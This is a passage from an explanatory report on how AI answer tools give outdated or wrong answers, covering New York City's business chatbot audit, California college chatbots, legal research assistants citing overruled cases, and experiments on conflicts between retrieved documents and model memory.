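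The audit has only one sentence about how the city maintained the bot's information. Based on what they had learned about content governance, meaning how that information is approved and changed, the auditors wrote that the office kept updating the underlying data and that this might make answers inconsistent. Updates could explain why an answer changes over several days, but they don't explain well why the bot gave different answers to the same question in quick succession, or why word order affected its answers. The auditors did not report who approved the updates or how often they were made, and none of their seven recommendations was to name an owner for each page. The closest was to run structured tests to find the bot's flaws and improve the quality of its data.

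### How the office arrived at 95%

The technology office rejected all seven recommendations. In its written reply, published with the audit (New York City Comptroller, 2025), it said the bot's accuracy was over 95% week after week, with "nearly zero hallucinations" and negative feedback on about 2.25% of responses. The auditors calculated from the office's own data that accuracy in August 2025 was between 84.8% and 92.7%. Of the 70 feedback votes from July and August, 50 (71.4%) were negative.

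The accuracy figures differ because of what each side divided by. The office's weekly reports contained two totals, the number of questions users had asked and a smaller number of "user prompts recorded". The office divided by the smaller one. In an invented week, users ask 1,000 questions, the system records 900, and reviewers judge 855 answers accurate:

855 ÷ 900 = 95.0%

855 ÷ 1,000 = 85.5%

Both calculations are correct, but the first leaves out 100 questions and the second counts them all as failures, which may be too harsh. If reviewers never graded those answers, the true figure could be anywhere from 85.5% (all wrong) to 95.5% (all right). The audit contains no explanation from the office of why some questions went unrecorded, which would be needed to narrow that range. When calculating its rate, the office also excluded responses that its reviewers had marked as having "Room for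 Improvement".

The feedback figures also depend on which total the votes are divided by. Users asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025, and left 50 negative votes and 20 positive ones. Dividing the negative votes by 2,200 gives about 2.3%, close to the office's number, but the same method would give an approval rate of 0.9%. The auditors objected that the office was counting everyone who didn't vote as satisfied. Their own figure, 71.4% negative, counts only the 70 votes. It may overstate dissatisfaction, because only about 3% of questions drew a vote and annoyed users may be more likely to leave one.

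The office's figure for hallucinations covers answers that were false or fabricated, detached from the facts, or based on material outside the city's business and 311 pages. This definition excludes refusals. A reviewer who checks answers against the city's pages would also pass an outdated minimum wage if the page was equally out of date.

The office accused the auditors of relying on "isolated examples without proportional context". That criticism has some merit, since the auditors acknowledge that their test results can't be projected onto all questions. The tests show that failures happened, but not how often. The office added that generative AI will always carry some risk of inconsistent answers, and that it already reviewed responses every week and ran structured tests. As evidence of the testing, it gave the auditors a one-page summary from 2023, which the auditors found too thin to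 assess. The office's report for August 2025 recorded no inconsistent responses, although the auditors had found some easily.

At the office's own figure of 95% accuracy, 2,200 questions over two months would produce about 110 inaccurate answers. An average also gives a wrong opening time the same weight as a wrong answer about tips, and a business owner can't tell which answers are wrong.

### Removal

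Zohran Mamdani, who succeeded Adams as mayor in January 2026, called the bot "functionally unusable" and proposed scrapping it to save money, putting its cost at around half a million dollars. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that by then visitors had to accept the bot's limitations before using it, and that the city had taken it down by 4 February. A notice said the "beta test has ended" and directed visitors to the city's website.

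That website needs the same upkeep as the bot's sources did. The minimum wage rose to $17 on 1 January, and in March a state law on accepting cash took effect alongside the city's, according to WABC's *New York State law requiring stores to accept cash payments takes effect* (2026). The technology office still oversees the city's other AI tools. Smart Cities Dive reports that a state audit in August 2026 found the office had not finished its procedures for ensuring data quality and monitoring accuracy. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) adds that the office relies on agencies to report their own AI tools.

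## California community colleges: answer libraries that fell out of date

Many of California's community colleges (public two-year colleges) run chatbots that answer questions about admissions, financial aid and campus services. Reporters tested several of them for *California colleges spend millions on faulty AI systems*, a March 2026 article by The Markup and CalMatters. The bots usually answered common questions correctly but often got more specific ones wrong. The Los Angeles district's bot answers from a library of questions and answers that staff maintain by hand and check once or twice a year.

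### What the bots got wrong

When reporters asked East Los Angeles College's bot who the current president was, it named Alberto Román, who had left in 2025 to become chancellor of the district. It also gave the wrong hours and dates for the financial aid office. Fresno City College's bot, from the same supplier, gave wrong locations and hours for some offices.

Out-of-date text is the most likely explanation for the wrong president and probably for the wrong hours, but other errors had a different cause. When reporters asked the East Los Angeles bot in Spanish whether they needed a Social Security number to enrol, it sent them to the registrar's office to update their number. When they asked in English, it discussed financial aid. Reanna Carlson, a student at Fresno City College, got accurate information about free food on campus only when she made a typo, and reporters who repeated the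 test got the same result.

These look like matching errors. A bot with an answer library compares each new question with the stored ones and returns the answer to the closest one. If it picks the wrong match, the student gets an answer to a different question, and that answer may be up to date. Fresno's bot evidently had the information about free food, so reviewing its answers more often would not have helped Carlson find it.

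Santa Monica College's bot, which answers from the college's website, did better on most questions. At first it failed to mention the campus wellness centre when reporters asked about mental health counselling, but it now does. The Markup doesn't report scores or how many questions were asked, so the tests are only weak evidence that one design is more accurate than the other.

Neither design is clearly cheaper. The Los Angeles district has approved about $3.8 million in chatbot contracts and amendments since 2021, covering the years to 2029. That is roughly $50,000 a year for each of its nine colleges, close to the $57,000 a year that Santa Monica pays for its one college. The district that includes Fresno has a three-year contract for nearly $870,000, which also covers text messaging and live chat with staff. Officials argue that having staff answer the same questions around the clock would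 cost far more.

### How staff maintain the library

Betsy Regalado, an associate vice chancellor of the Los Angeles district, told The Markup that staff at all nine colleges help maintain and review the library. If a question isn't in it, she said, people get no answer or an inaccurate one.

The district originally bought its bot from Ocelot, which later merged with another supplier, Gravyty. According to *Reviewing and Updating the Ocelot Chat Bot Knowledge Base*, a California college's staff guide to the same product, Ocelot writes a general library of answers and updates it when regulations change. The college adds answers about itself and can reword the general ones. A reworded answer moves to the college's own section, so the college presumably takes over its upkeep. Staff can give an answer a review date, and the software emails the bot's administrators 30 days beforehand. The date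 is optional, and an answer without one triggers no reminder.

According to the guide, a reworded general answer goes live in about 15 minutes. The long delay comes earlier, before anyone notices that the answer is wrong.

Some colleges check their bots more often. A document from Moorpark College describes monthly reports on people's conversations with Ventura College's bot, which also uses Ocelot. Such reports can reveal questions the bot failed to answer. An outdated answer is harder to spot, because it looks correct to any reader who doesn't know the fact has changed.

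### How long a wrong answer lasts

Suppose staff check every answer at regular intervals of length *T*, and a fact is equally likely to change at any moment between two checks. If it changes just after a check, the answer stays wrong for almost the whole interval. If it changes just before the next check, staff correct it almost at once. The average is halfway between:

expected time wrong = *T* / 2

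With yearly reviews, an answer that goes out of date stays wrong for six months on average and twelve at most. Reviewing twice a year halves both figures. The Los Angeles colleges average 5,000 to 7,000 chatbot interactions a month, so over six months there would be 30,000 to 42,000 interactions, though only a few would concern the outdated fact.

The same reasoning gives the number of wrong answers in the library. If 200 of a library's 1,000 answers go out of date each year at an even pace, then with a yearly review the number of wrong answers rises from zero just after one review to 200 just before the next, for an average of 100. Reviewing twice a year cuts the average to 50.

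These figures assume that reviewers catch every error. If they catch four out of five, one outdated answer in five remains for another full interval, one in 25 for a second, and so on. This adds a quarter of an interval on average, which raises the expected time an outdated answer remains in use under yearly review from six months to nine.

Many college facts also change at predictable times. If the financial aid office changes its hours every July and staff review the answer library every June, the listed hours are wrong for eleven months of the year. Moving the review to August reduces that to one month with no extra work.

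The largest improvement would come from having the people who change a fact report it. If an office tells the library's editor within a day in nine cases out of ten, and the yearly review catches the rest, the average time an answer stays out of date falls from six months to about 19 days. This requires each answer to have an owner, and the office to know who that is.

### Bots that read the website

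The other design has a language model write answers from the college's web pages. Santa Monica began with a library of answers loaded by hand and later moved to a system that uses ChatGPT and scans the college's site, supplied by Gecko. Esau Tovar, the dean of enrolment services, told The Markup that the bot's accuracy depends on how current and complete the website is. The college therefore prioritises updating the site, and prefers "good answers with fewer errors" to "great answers with potentially more errors".

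With this design, staff can maintain one copy of each fact instead of two. They have to correct the website anyway, and visitors who spot a mistake there may report it. The bot can also answer questions that nobody thought to put in a library. But it depends on a well-maintained website. Pablo Aguirre, a student at East Los Angeles College, told reporters that some of the college's pages didn't load and others were hard to find.

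The bot's index can still lag behind the website. Ocelot says its software re-reads a college's pages every other week unless the college chooses a different interval. At the default interval, a correction takes a week on average to reach the bot, though staff can start a re-read by hand. A week is much better than six months, but it doesn't include the time before somebody corrects the page.

Pages on the same website also contradict each other. Ocelot's *Steps For Launching Automatic Content Generation* advises colleges to look for conflicting pages, such as one that requires a handwritten signature on a form and another that allows an electronic signature if a staff member is present. The software gives equal weight to every page a college selects, so staff can't make the official policy outrank an old handout. They have to correct or exclude the handout.

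Gecko also lets staff choose which pages its bot reads and override particular answers. In its marketing article *Hallucinations, Bad Data, and Trust*, Gecko acknowledges that university websites contain outdated pages but tells customers that most of the problems are "stylistic, not factual". That is too optimistic, since office hours and staff names are facts that often go out of date.

### The argument for vetted answers

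The case for a vetted library is strongest in financial aid, where a wrong answer can cost a student money. *FAFSA and Student Loan Help Is No Place for AI* (2025), an article from the US think tank New America, opposed a proposal to replace federal call-centre staff with generative AI. Its author had worked in the financial aid office at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and helped set up a chatbot there that gave only information the office had vetted.

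In one test, ChatGPT was asked whether a student whose parents earn $54,000 would get a Pell Grant, a federal grant for students with financial need. It based its answer on the Expected Family Contribution, a measure the government had stopped using two years earlier. This is good evidence against relying on a general-purpose chatbot for financial aid advice, but weaker evidence against a bot that answers from a college's current aid pages. A vetted library could contain the same mistake if staff wrote the entry before the rule changed and nobody revised it.

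The article has a better argument about responsibility. When a call-centre worker makes a mistake, someone can find out who made it and correct it. A library answer can likewise have a named author, and every student who asks gets the same approved text. But staff can't directly edit the answers that Ocelot's product generates, and the wording may change each time a student asks.

Many financial aid questions also depend on details the student hasn't given, such as a parent's recent death or a lost job. A fixed answer can't take those into account, but staff can word it to direct the student to an adviser. Bryan Hartanto, an international student at Santa Monica, told The Markup that the newer bot was a useful starting point, but that he would still ask a person about anything affecting his visa.

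### UCLA's figures

UCLA has published figures on its own move to generated answers. Staff updated the information in its older bot, Ask Joe, by hand. *UCLA launches AI-powered virtual assistant for admissions, financial aid questions* (Thomas, 2025) reports that Jesus Ramirez, a director in the university's technology department, considered such bots prone to outdated answers because admissions and aid policies change often. The department piloted a generative assistant in spring 2025 and launched BruinChat, which runs on Gecko's system, on 28 August.

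According to UCLA's *AI in Action*, accuracy in the pilot improved from 62.83% to 82.04%, which cut the share of inaccurate answers roughly in half. If the higher rate had applied to all of the roughly 9,500 questions the pilot handled, about 1,700 answers would still have been inaccurate. Conversations rose by 73% and questions answered by 53%, but UCLA had promoted the pilot at student orientation and on its financial aid phone lines, which probably accounts for some of the increase.

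The technology department, which helped run the project, published these figures without defining accuracy or saying who graded the answers. If graders counted "I don't know" as inaccurate, some of the gain may have come from answering more questions rather than from fresher information. The 62.83% may be Ask Joe's score, but the department presents the figures as improvements since the pilot began, so it could also be the pilot's own early score.

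The figures also don't measure BruinChat after its launch. Thomas describes the pilot as a beta version of BruinChat, but UCLA describes a vendor comparison after the pilot, so the pilot and the launched version may have used different products.

UCLA also credits BruinChat with removing the need for manual content updates, but staff still have to update the web pages it reads. Anna Ahearn, the product manager, told Thomas that staff also review users' feedback. When the bot's confidence in an answer is low, it refers the student to the relevant office.

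### The Northridge trial

A four-year randomised trial at California State University, Northridge provides stronger evidence about college chatbots, but it did not test whether the bot's answers were correct. *Scaling student support with conversational artificial intelligence* (Mata, Russell and Page, 2026) compared 4,361 students assigned to receive text messages from the university's bot with 4,347 who were not. Among students who had not yet registered for classes in summer 2018, a reminder raised registration over the next two weeks by 34 percentage points. The bot had no detectable effect on grades, graduation or whether students stayed enrolled.

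Mata and colleagues describe how staff add to the bot's answer library. When the software can't match a question to an answer with enough confidence, it passes the question to a staff member, whose reply goes to the student and into the library. This fills gaps but won't catch outdated answers, because questions that still match them aren't passed to staff. The paper describes no schedule for reviewing old answers.

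The study supports giving one office responsibility for the bot, which at Northridge is the registrar's. But cooperation between offices was hard to sustain. Messages to selected groups of students, which often required data from other departments, fell from 36% to 6% of all message campaigns over four years. Mata and colleagues suggest this was partly because sharing data took effort. An answer library needs similar cooperation whenever an office changes its hours.

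### The planned switch in Los Angeles

Regalado told The Markup that all nine Los Angeles colleges would move to Gravyty's platform as early as late spring 2026, at no extra cost. The new system would generate answers from college and external websites. It is unclear whether the district switched on schedule.

Santa Ana College, another Ocelot customer, had planned a similar move the year before. Its *Technology Advisory Committee (SACTAC) Minutes* (2025) record that Ocelot was merging with a platform called Ivy, and that the college expected to launch the new system together with its new website. That timing gives staff a chance to remove old pages before the bot reads them.

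Adding generated answers doesn't necessarily remove the old library. According to Ocelot's *Virtual Assistant*, the supplier's existing software looks in the library first and generates an answer only if it finds no match. It would therefore use a library entry naming Román even if a web page named his successor. The Los Angeles system may work differently, but a college using Ocelot's arrangement would need to correct or delete outdated library entries before the switch.

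Ocelot suggests writing a fixed answer when a generated one is wrong, so staff would also keep adding entries that they have to maintain. The software can save generated answers too, and it removes them from the library if a source page changes. But Ocelot says that once a staff member edits a saved answer, later changes to the page no longer affect it. Microsoft's question-and-answer tool has the same weakness.

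In May 2026 the state chancellor's office sent the colleges guidance on AI safety, *AI Memo Series, Part 2* (Hayward, 2026). Its first example of a risk is a financial aid bot that gives incorrect policy advice. The memo recommends a tested route from the bot to a staff member and encourages users to check the bot's answers, but it doesn't address how often colleges should review the bot's sources. A route to staff helps when the bot says it has no answer, but a student who gets a clear but outdated answer has little reason to contact staff.

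## Legal research tools and overruled cases

Legal publishers have to keep old judgments because lawyers still need to read them, whereas colleges can delete an answer once it goes out of date. When a court overrules an earlier case, it declares that courts should no longer follow that case as precedent, but the old judgment stays in the database as the judges wrote it. An AI tool that searches the database can therefore keep finding superseded law, however well the publisher maintains the database. Legal publishers have one advantage over the operators in the earlier sections, because for more than 150 years they have recorded which cases later courts have overruled.

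### Why overruled law is hard to spot

A precedent is a past decision that lower courts must follow in similar disputes. A separate document can cancel the rule it sets without changing the text of the original judgment. Statutes have the same problem. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) notes that a binding court decision can change the legal effect of a provision without changing the provision's text.

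Comparing the two texts may not reveal the change either. *CaseFacts* (2026), which presents a collection of legal claims for testing fact-checking software, found a standard program for detecting contradictions inadequate, so it shortlisted similar claims and gave a language model the dates of both rulings to establish which came first.

The old case may also appear in far more text than the case that overruled it. Courts cited *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, a leading abortion case from 1992, for thirty years before the US Supreme Court overruled it in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* in June 2022. For years afterwards, a search for similar text will find many passages that apply the old rule, and a model will have been trained on many of them.

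An overruling can be partial, because a judgment often decides several points and a later court may reject only one. It can also apply only in some places. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) asked AI tools whether private citizens in the Eighth Circuit, a group of seven US states, can sue under Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act. A recent ruling by that circuit's appeals court had changed the answer there but did not bind courts in other circuits.

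Only some courts have the power to overrule a given case, and a case can regain its force. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) gives an example in which a judgment seems invalid because it contradicts a binding precedent. The judgment is valid if a higher court had already overruled that precedent.

These difficulties led one team to avoid searching case law. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) describes a search tool for lawyers who represent people who cannot afford one. The designers considered including all state and federal cases, but decided this was too unreliable without information on which were still good law. They cite an estimate that higher courts later reverse about 7.8% of lower-court decisions. Their tool instead searches past briefs and office documents, including alerts about overturned cases.

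### Citators

Lawyers use a citator to check whether a case is still good law. It lists the later cases that cite the case and shows how they treated it. Frank Shepard began publishing one in 1873, on gummed sheets that lawyers could cut up and paste into their law reports. LexisNexis now publishes Shepard's Citations. Its main rival, KeyCite, dates from the 1990s and is part of Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's legal database.

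When a court publishes a judgment, the citator's editors identify the earlier cases it cites and classify how the court treated each one. The court may have followed the case, limited it, criticised it, distinguished it (found that it doesn't apply because the facts are different) or overruled it. The editors add this classification to the earlier case's record, so a lawyer who opens that case sees a coloured flag and a link to the later one.

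A citator is a working example of a supersession record. Each entry identifies the old document, the newer one and how they are related, and a named publisher is responsible for keeping the entries accurate. New York City's chatbot had no clear equivalent to a citator.

Citators still need careful reading. A red flag in KeyCite means a case is no longer good law on at least one point, so the rest of the judgment may still stand. *Validate Your Authority* (2026) points out that citator editors also make mistakes. A flag also applies only to a particular case, but the outdated rule can appear in other judgments that described it while it was in force.

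### The Stanford study

By early 2024 both publishers were selling AI assistants that answered from their databases. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and Thomson Reuters promised answers "grounded in good law". Magesh and colleagues, based mainly at Stanford University, tested these claims that spring. Their results apply to the products as they were then, and LexisNexis released a new version of its assistant soon after the team tested it.

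The team wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly in advance, so they couldn't pick questions the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, some of them from practice bar exams. Another 70 depended on place or time, such as issues on which regional courts disagree or on which the law had recently changed. Thirty were about simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 had a false premise.

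Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. They counted an answer as incomplete if the tool refused to answer or gave correct information without a source. Their definition of hallucination covers more than invented cases, which are the legal equivalent of Cursor's invented login policy. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues for a similarly broad test, because a real citation can still be to the wrong court or date.

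| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without documents. The team graded the answers by hand. A second grader, who had not seen the original grades, graded a sample of 48 answers and agreed with the original grade on 85.4% of them.

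The study has no separate error rate for overruled law. The closest figure is for what the team called inapplicable authority, meaning a source from the wrong jurisdiction or court, one about the wrong statute, or one that a later court has overruled. It contributed to 38% of the hallucinated answers from Lexis+ AI, 23% of Westlaw's and 34% of Ask Practical Law AI's. Multiplying by the overall hallucination rates gives the share of all answers:

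Lexis+ AI: 0.38 × 17% ≈ 6%

Westlaw: 0.23 × 33% ≈ 8%

Ask Practical Law AI: 0.34 × 17% ≈ 6%

Overruled cases account for only part of these shares, but individual examples show how such errors get past a citator. In one, Lexis+ AI stated that police could search a car for a driver's identity documents under a California case, *Arturo D.*, and cited as support *People v. Lopez*, which overruled *Arturo D.* In another, it described a Missouri ban on sleeping on state land as current law and cited the judgment that struck the ban down.

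Westlaw's tool failed differently, sometimes stating a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspected that the software wrote its text first, added citations afterwards and left out any case with a red flag. If so, the citator check needed to run before the model wrote anything, because running it afterwards removed the citation that could have revealed the error but left the error in the answer.

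One answer in the study's key later went out of date. Ask Practical Law AI had said that people under domestic-violence restraining orders can be barred from buying guns in the Fifth Circuit. The study marked this wrong because that circuit's appeals court had found the federal ban unconstitutional in *United States v. Rahimi*. On 21 June 2024, about two months after the test, the Supreme Court reversed that ruling and upheld the ban.

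### A question about abortion law, answered from *Casey*

One of the registered questions was "When does the undue burden standard apply in abortion cases?" Under *Casey*, a state could not place an undue burden on abortion before the fetus was viable. *Dobbs* ended that protection. Courts now apply rational basis review to federal constitutional challenges and uphold an abortion law if the legislature could have thought it would serve a legitimate interest.

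A search engine that matches text gets no warning of this from the question. The phrase "undue burden" appears throughout *Casey*, in later judgments that applied it, and in *Dobbs*, where the court rejected it. The citator contains the missing information, but only for someone who looks up the right case:

| Document | Why the search finds it | What the citator records | Proper use in the answer |
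|---|---|---|---|
| *Casey* (1992) | It sets out the undue burden standard | *Dobbs* overruled it | As history only |
| A later judgment describing *Casey* | It repeats the standard in similar words | Possibly nothing negative | Only for points that don't depend on *Casey* |
| *Dobbs* (2022) | It discusses the standard in order to reject it | It overruled *Casey* | As the source of the current federal rule |

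In a trial before the main study, Lexis+ AI made the error described in the table's middle row. It gave the undue burden standard as current law and cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real case that no court had overturned. The passage it relied on described *Casey*. The tool displayed a positive Shepard's symbol beside *Reynolds*, which was accurate for that case but made the wrong answer look more reliable.

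Ask Practical Law AI made the same mistake even though its search had found better, up-to-date documents. It answered that the standard applies to state regulations before viability, and cited three articles by Thomson Reuters lawyers. All three discussed the reversal of *Roe v. Wade* (the 1973 case that first recognised the right) and of *Casey*, and one had "Overturning of Roe v. Wade" in its title. The model may have relied on what it learned in training or misread the text. The researchers could not tell which, because the tool listed the documents it had retrieved but not the exact passages it gave the model.

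A correct answer has to challenge the question's premise by explaining that the undue burden standard has not applied to federal constitutional challenges since *Dobbs* overruled *Casey* on 24 June 2022, and that courts now use rational basis review. It should add that some state constitutions protect abortion separately, so the rule for a particular law may depend on the state. If a historian asked which standard federal courts applied in 2015, the right answer would be *Casey*'s undue burden standard.

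For the model to receive *Dobbs* before writing, the software would have to look up every case whose rule appears in a retrieved passage, as well as the cases it plans to cite. It would find the name *Casey* in the *Reynolds* passage, and the citator would show that *Dobbs* overruled *Casey*. Both publishers already had the records for this in 2024.

### The vendors' replies

The first version of the study, in May 2024, covered Ask Practical Law AI but not AI-Assisted Research, Westlaw's main research assistant. In a statement in Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024), Thomson Reuters said the researchers had used the wrong product, because Ask Practical Law AI was not meant for researching cases and statutes. LawNext (2024) objected that the study quoted a Westlaw executive, Mike Dahn, as saying that retrieval reduces hallucinations "to nearly zero", although Dahn was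 talking about the product the researchers hadn't tested.

Both criticisms had some merit. Ask Practical Law AI searches only practical guides by the company's lawyers, which explains many of its incomplete answers. It doesn't explain the abortion answer, because the guides contained the correct law on that question. Magesh and colleagues report that Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access to the missing product, AI-Assisted Research. The company granted access after the first version of the study came out, and the product hallucinated about twice as often as the other two tools.

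Dahn then replied that internal tests at Thomson Reuters showed about 90% accuracy "based on how our customers use it", according to Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024). In a post on a company site, Dahn added that many customers had run side-by-side tests and chosen Westlaw.

The 90% and the study's 42% may both be correct. The Stanford questions were deliberately difficult, and Magesh and colleagues don't claim that their rates match everyday use. One false statement was enough to fail an answer, and Westlaw's answers were the longest, averaging 350 words. But Dahn's figure is much weaker evidence, because it came from internal tests, while the researchers published their questions and grading rules.

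LexisNexis defended a narrower claim. When it released the new version of its assistant, it wrote that it was promising "not perfection" but linked citations that would all be free of hallucinations. The abortion answer meets that standard because its link led to a real case.

### Whether a model can find the overruling itself

An incomplete citator would matter less if a model could reliably recognise an overruling from the judgment. *Large Legal Fictions* (2024) asked models to recall the year in which the Supreme Court overruled each of 279 cases. *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (Zhang, Savelka and Ashley, 2025) gave five models a task that looks easier, because they had the full text of the later judgment.

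They used 236 pairs of Supreme Court cases from a list in the Constitution Annotated, an official guide to the US Constitution. The list includes a case only if a majority of the court explicitly said it was overruling that case. The overruling judgments have a median length of about 17,600 words.

Each model had three tasks. It had to name the case or cases that the judgment overruled, confirm a true statement that the later case overruled the earlier one, and reject the impossible claim that the earlier case overruled the later one.

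| Model | Named every overruled case | Confirmed the true statement | Rejected the impossible one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.2% | 75.4% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3% | 42.4% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.5% | 6.4% | 62.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.8% | 11.9% | 91.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.1% | 1.3% | 97.5% |

When asked to confirm real overrulings, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "unknown" 131 times. GPT-5 did so only three times but wrongly answered "false" 55 times. For a lawyer, "unknown" is the safer mistake, since it prompts a check, while "false" suggests that the old case is still good law.

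Zhang and colleagues plausibly take the high scores in the last column as evidence that the models understand simple chronology, but a model that answered "false" to everything would also score 100% there. The lowest scores in the first column are hard to explain by legal difficulty alone, and may partly reflect the models' trouble with long inputs or the required answer format.

The models made three kinds of mistake when naming cases. Sometimes they gave only part of the answer, as when one response listed just one of the two cases that *Payne v. Tennessee* overruled. Sometimes they picked a case that the judgment merely mentioned. They also named cases that did not appear in the text. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite answered that *Garland v. Washington*, from 1914, had overruled a case from 1925.

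Older judgments were harder for the models. GPT-5 correctly named the overruled cases for 82% of the overrulings since 1954, but for only 35% of those before 1882. The early group contains only 17 pairs, so the 35% figure is uncertain. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores fell much less, from 75% to 65%.

Much stronger models have since replaced these, so the scores probably understate what current models can do. But the study left out cases that a later court only limited or distinguished, which are less clear-cut. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) found that models have particular trouble judging citations to distinguished or criticised cases, though it had at most 37 examples of each type.

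A public list that people had checked already contained the answer for all 236 pairs. A tool that consults such a list doesn't need to find the overruling in 17,600 words of text, but it depends on the list being complete. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested the effect of missing entries. Four models checked whether cited documents were still in force, using a publisher's record of replacements. With a correct record, they did almost as well as a simple lookup. When the researchers deleted some entries, the models caught markedly fewer of the affected documents than they did from the texts alone, usually without comment.

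The models apparently treated a missing entry as evidence that a document was current. Labelling the record as unverified or incomplete restored most of the lost performance in three of the four models, but also brought back their false alarms. A legal tool that relies on a citator therefore needs to tell the model how complete the citator is, and that a case may have no flag only because no editor has recorded a problem.

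### Evaluations since 2024

In October 2025, the benchmarking company Vals AI published *VLAIR*, the most direct successor to the Stanford study. The company gave 200 legal research questions to three specialist products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), ChatGPT, and lawyers working without generative AI. The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. ChatGPT's accuracy was 80%, the same as the average for the specialist products.

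The specialist products scored six points higher for the quality of their sources, but ChatGPT did better on questions that needed the latest information. Vals AI notes that ChatGPT searches the web by default, while legal products often search only their own databases, which can be out of date. Scores were 14 points lower on average for questions that involved more than one jurisdiction, although there were only 14 such questions.

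The report includes no new figures for Lexis+ AI or Westlaw. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that all the market leaders were missing. Vals AI lets vendors withdraw before publication, and those that had signed up for an earlier legal research test chose not to take part in this one. The results are therefore a poor guide to the tools many lawyers use, and they may make the industry look better than it is if vendors with weaker products did not take part.

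*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tests outdated law more directly, with 60 questions on Indian contract law put to three chatbots. GPT-5.2 correctly answered all 20 questions on how contracts are formed, but only seven of ten on remedies that a 2018 law had amended. Perplexity got six of those ten right and Meta AI five. Ten questions are too few for a precise comparison. The amendment was about eight years old, so training data that ended before it is an unlikely explanation for the errors. The paper suggests that the larger volume of older case law may be responsible, but acknowledges that its test can't show this.

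*NitiBench+* (2026) scored models on questions from dated Thai court decisions, using current law as the standard. A tool for searching current law raised scores by 0.11 points where the legislature had amended the law and by 0.47 where it had repealed the law, but only for models that used the tool. The open-weight models scored at most 4.94 points with the tool and 5.75 when given the relevant sections directly. The paper also warns that a legal benchmark without dates becomes outdated without anyone noticing. A later section describes an experiment by Ahmed and colleagues that includes reversed legal rules.

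*Thomson* (2026), a technical report on continued training of language models, includes another test, in which a user asks for a paragraph to paste into a legal argument that relies on an overruled case. The model passes if it declines or explains why the case can't be used. This is closer to a lawyer's work than a quiz is, because the model has to notice the problem without being asked about it.

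Lawyers remain responsible for checking what these tools produce. A public defender quoted in *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) complained that the Westlaw and LexisNexis assistants often cite cases that do not support the stated principle. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. By then a public tracker listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026.

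Courts expect lawyers to verify what they file, whereas Air Canada's passenger did not have to check one part of the airline's website against another. California's State Bar has proposed a rule requiring lawyers to confirm that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. But a lawyer who checked the *Reynolds* citation would find a real case with a positive symbol beside it, and would discover the error only by also looking up *Casey*.

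## Experiments on conflicts between a document and the model's memory

The Stanford researchers could not tell whether Ask Practical Law AI's outdated answer on abortion came from the model's memory or from a misreading. Controlled experiments can distinguish these causes. Researchers ask a model a question with no document attached, which shows what it remembers, and then repeat the question with a passage that contradicts its answer.

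In early experiments, models tested in 2021 often ignored a passage that contradicted their memory, while models tested two years later readily replaced their answers with false ones from the passage. Much of the difference came from how the researchers produced the passages.

### Swapped names and convincing passages

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) used software to replace the answer in a passage with another name, date, number or place. For example, they changed "Germany" to "Taiwan" in a sentence about the United States declaring war on Germany in 1917. When asked whom the United States fought in the First World War, the model still answered "Germany".

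They kept only the questions that a model got right with the original passage, and calculated a memorization ratio:

memorization ratio = *p*(original) / [ *p*(original) + *p*(substitute) ]

Here *p*(original) is how often the model repeats the old answer after the swap, and *p*(substitute) is how often it gives the new one. A model trained on a general-knowledge collection repeated the old answer up to 20% of the time, and one trained on news questions did so up to 75% of the time. Larger models had higher ratios. The models were most likely to repeat answers they had seen in training.

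*Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) gave models several passages per question and found that they gave memorized answers much less often. Some memorized answers, between 2% and 15%, remained even when every passage contained the substitute answer.

In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2023), Xie, Zhang and colleagues suspected that swapping names made the false passages too easy to dismiss. In one of their examples, a swap made London the capital of the United States but left the Washington Monument in the same sentence, and ChatGPT still answered Washington D.C. So they had ChatGPT write passages from scratch supporting a false answer. One presents Néma as the capital of the Kingdom of France and describes the royal palace there.

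A separate program checked that each passage supported its answer. Xie and colleagues also dropped any question where a model changed its answer after reading its own memory written out as a passage, because that memory was too weak to test.

The models tended to keep to memory when names in a passage were swapped, as in 2021, but they readily adopted the answer of a coherent passage when it was the only evidence. The same models took both tests, so the wording of the passages explains the reversal better than progress in the models does. When the models received one passage that supported their memory and another that contradicted it, they tended to stay with memory, which Xie and colleagues call confirmation bias.

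### ClashEval

If a test contained only false passages, a model could get a perfect score by ignoring every document. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) therefore also includes cases in which the document is right and the model's memory is wrong.

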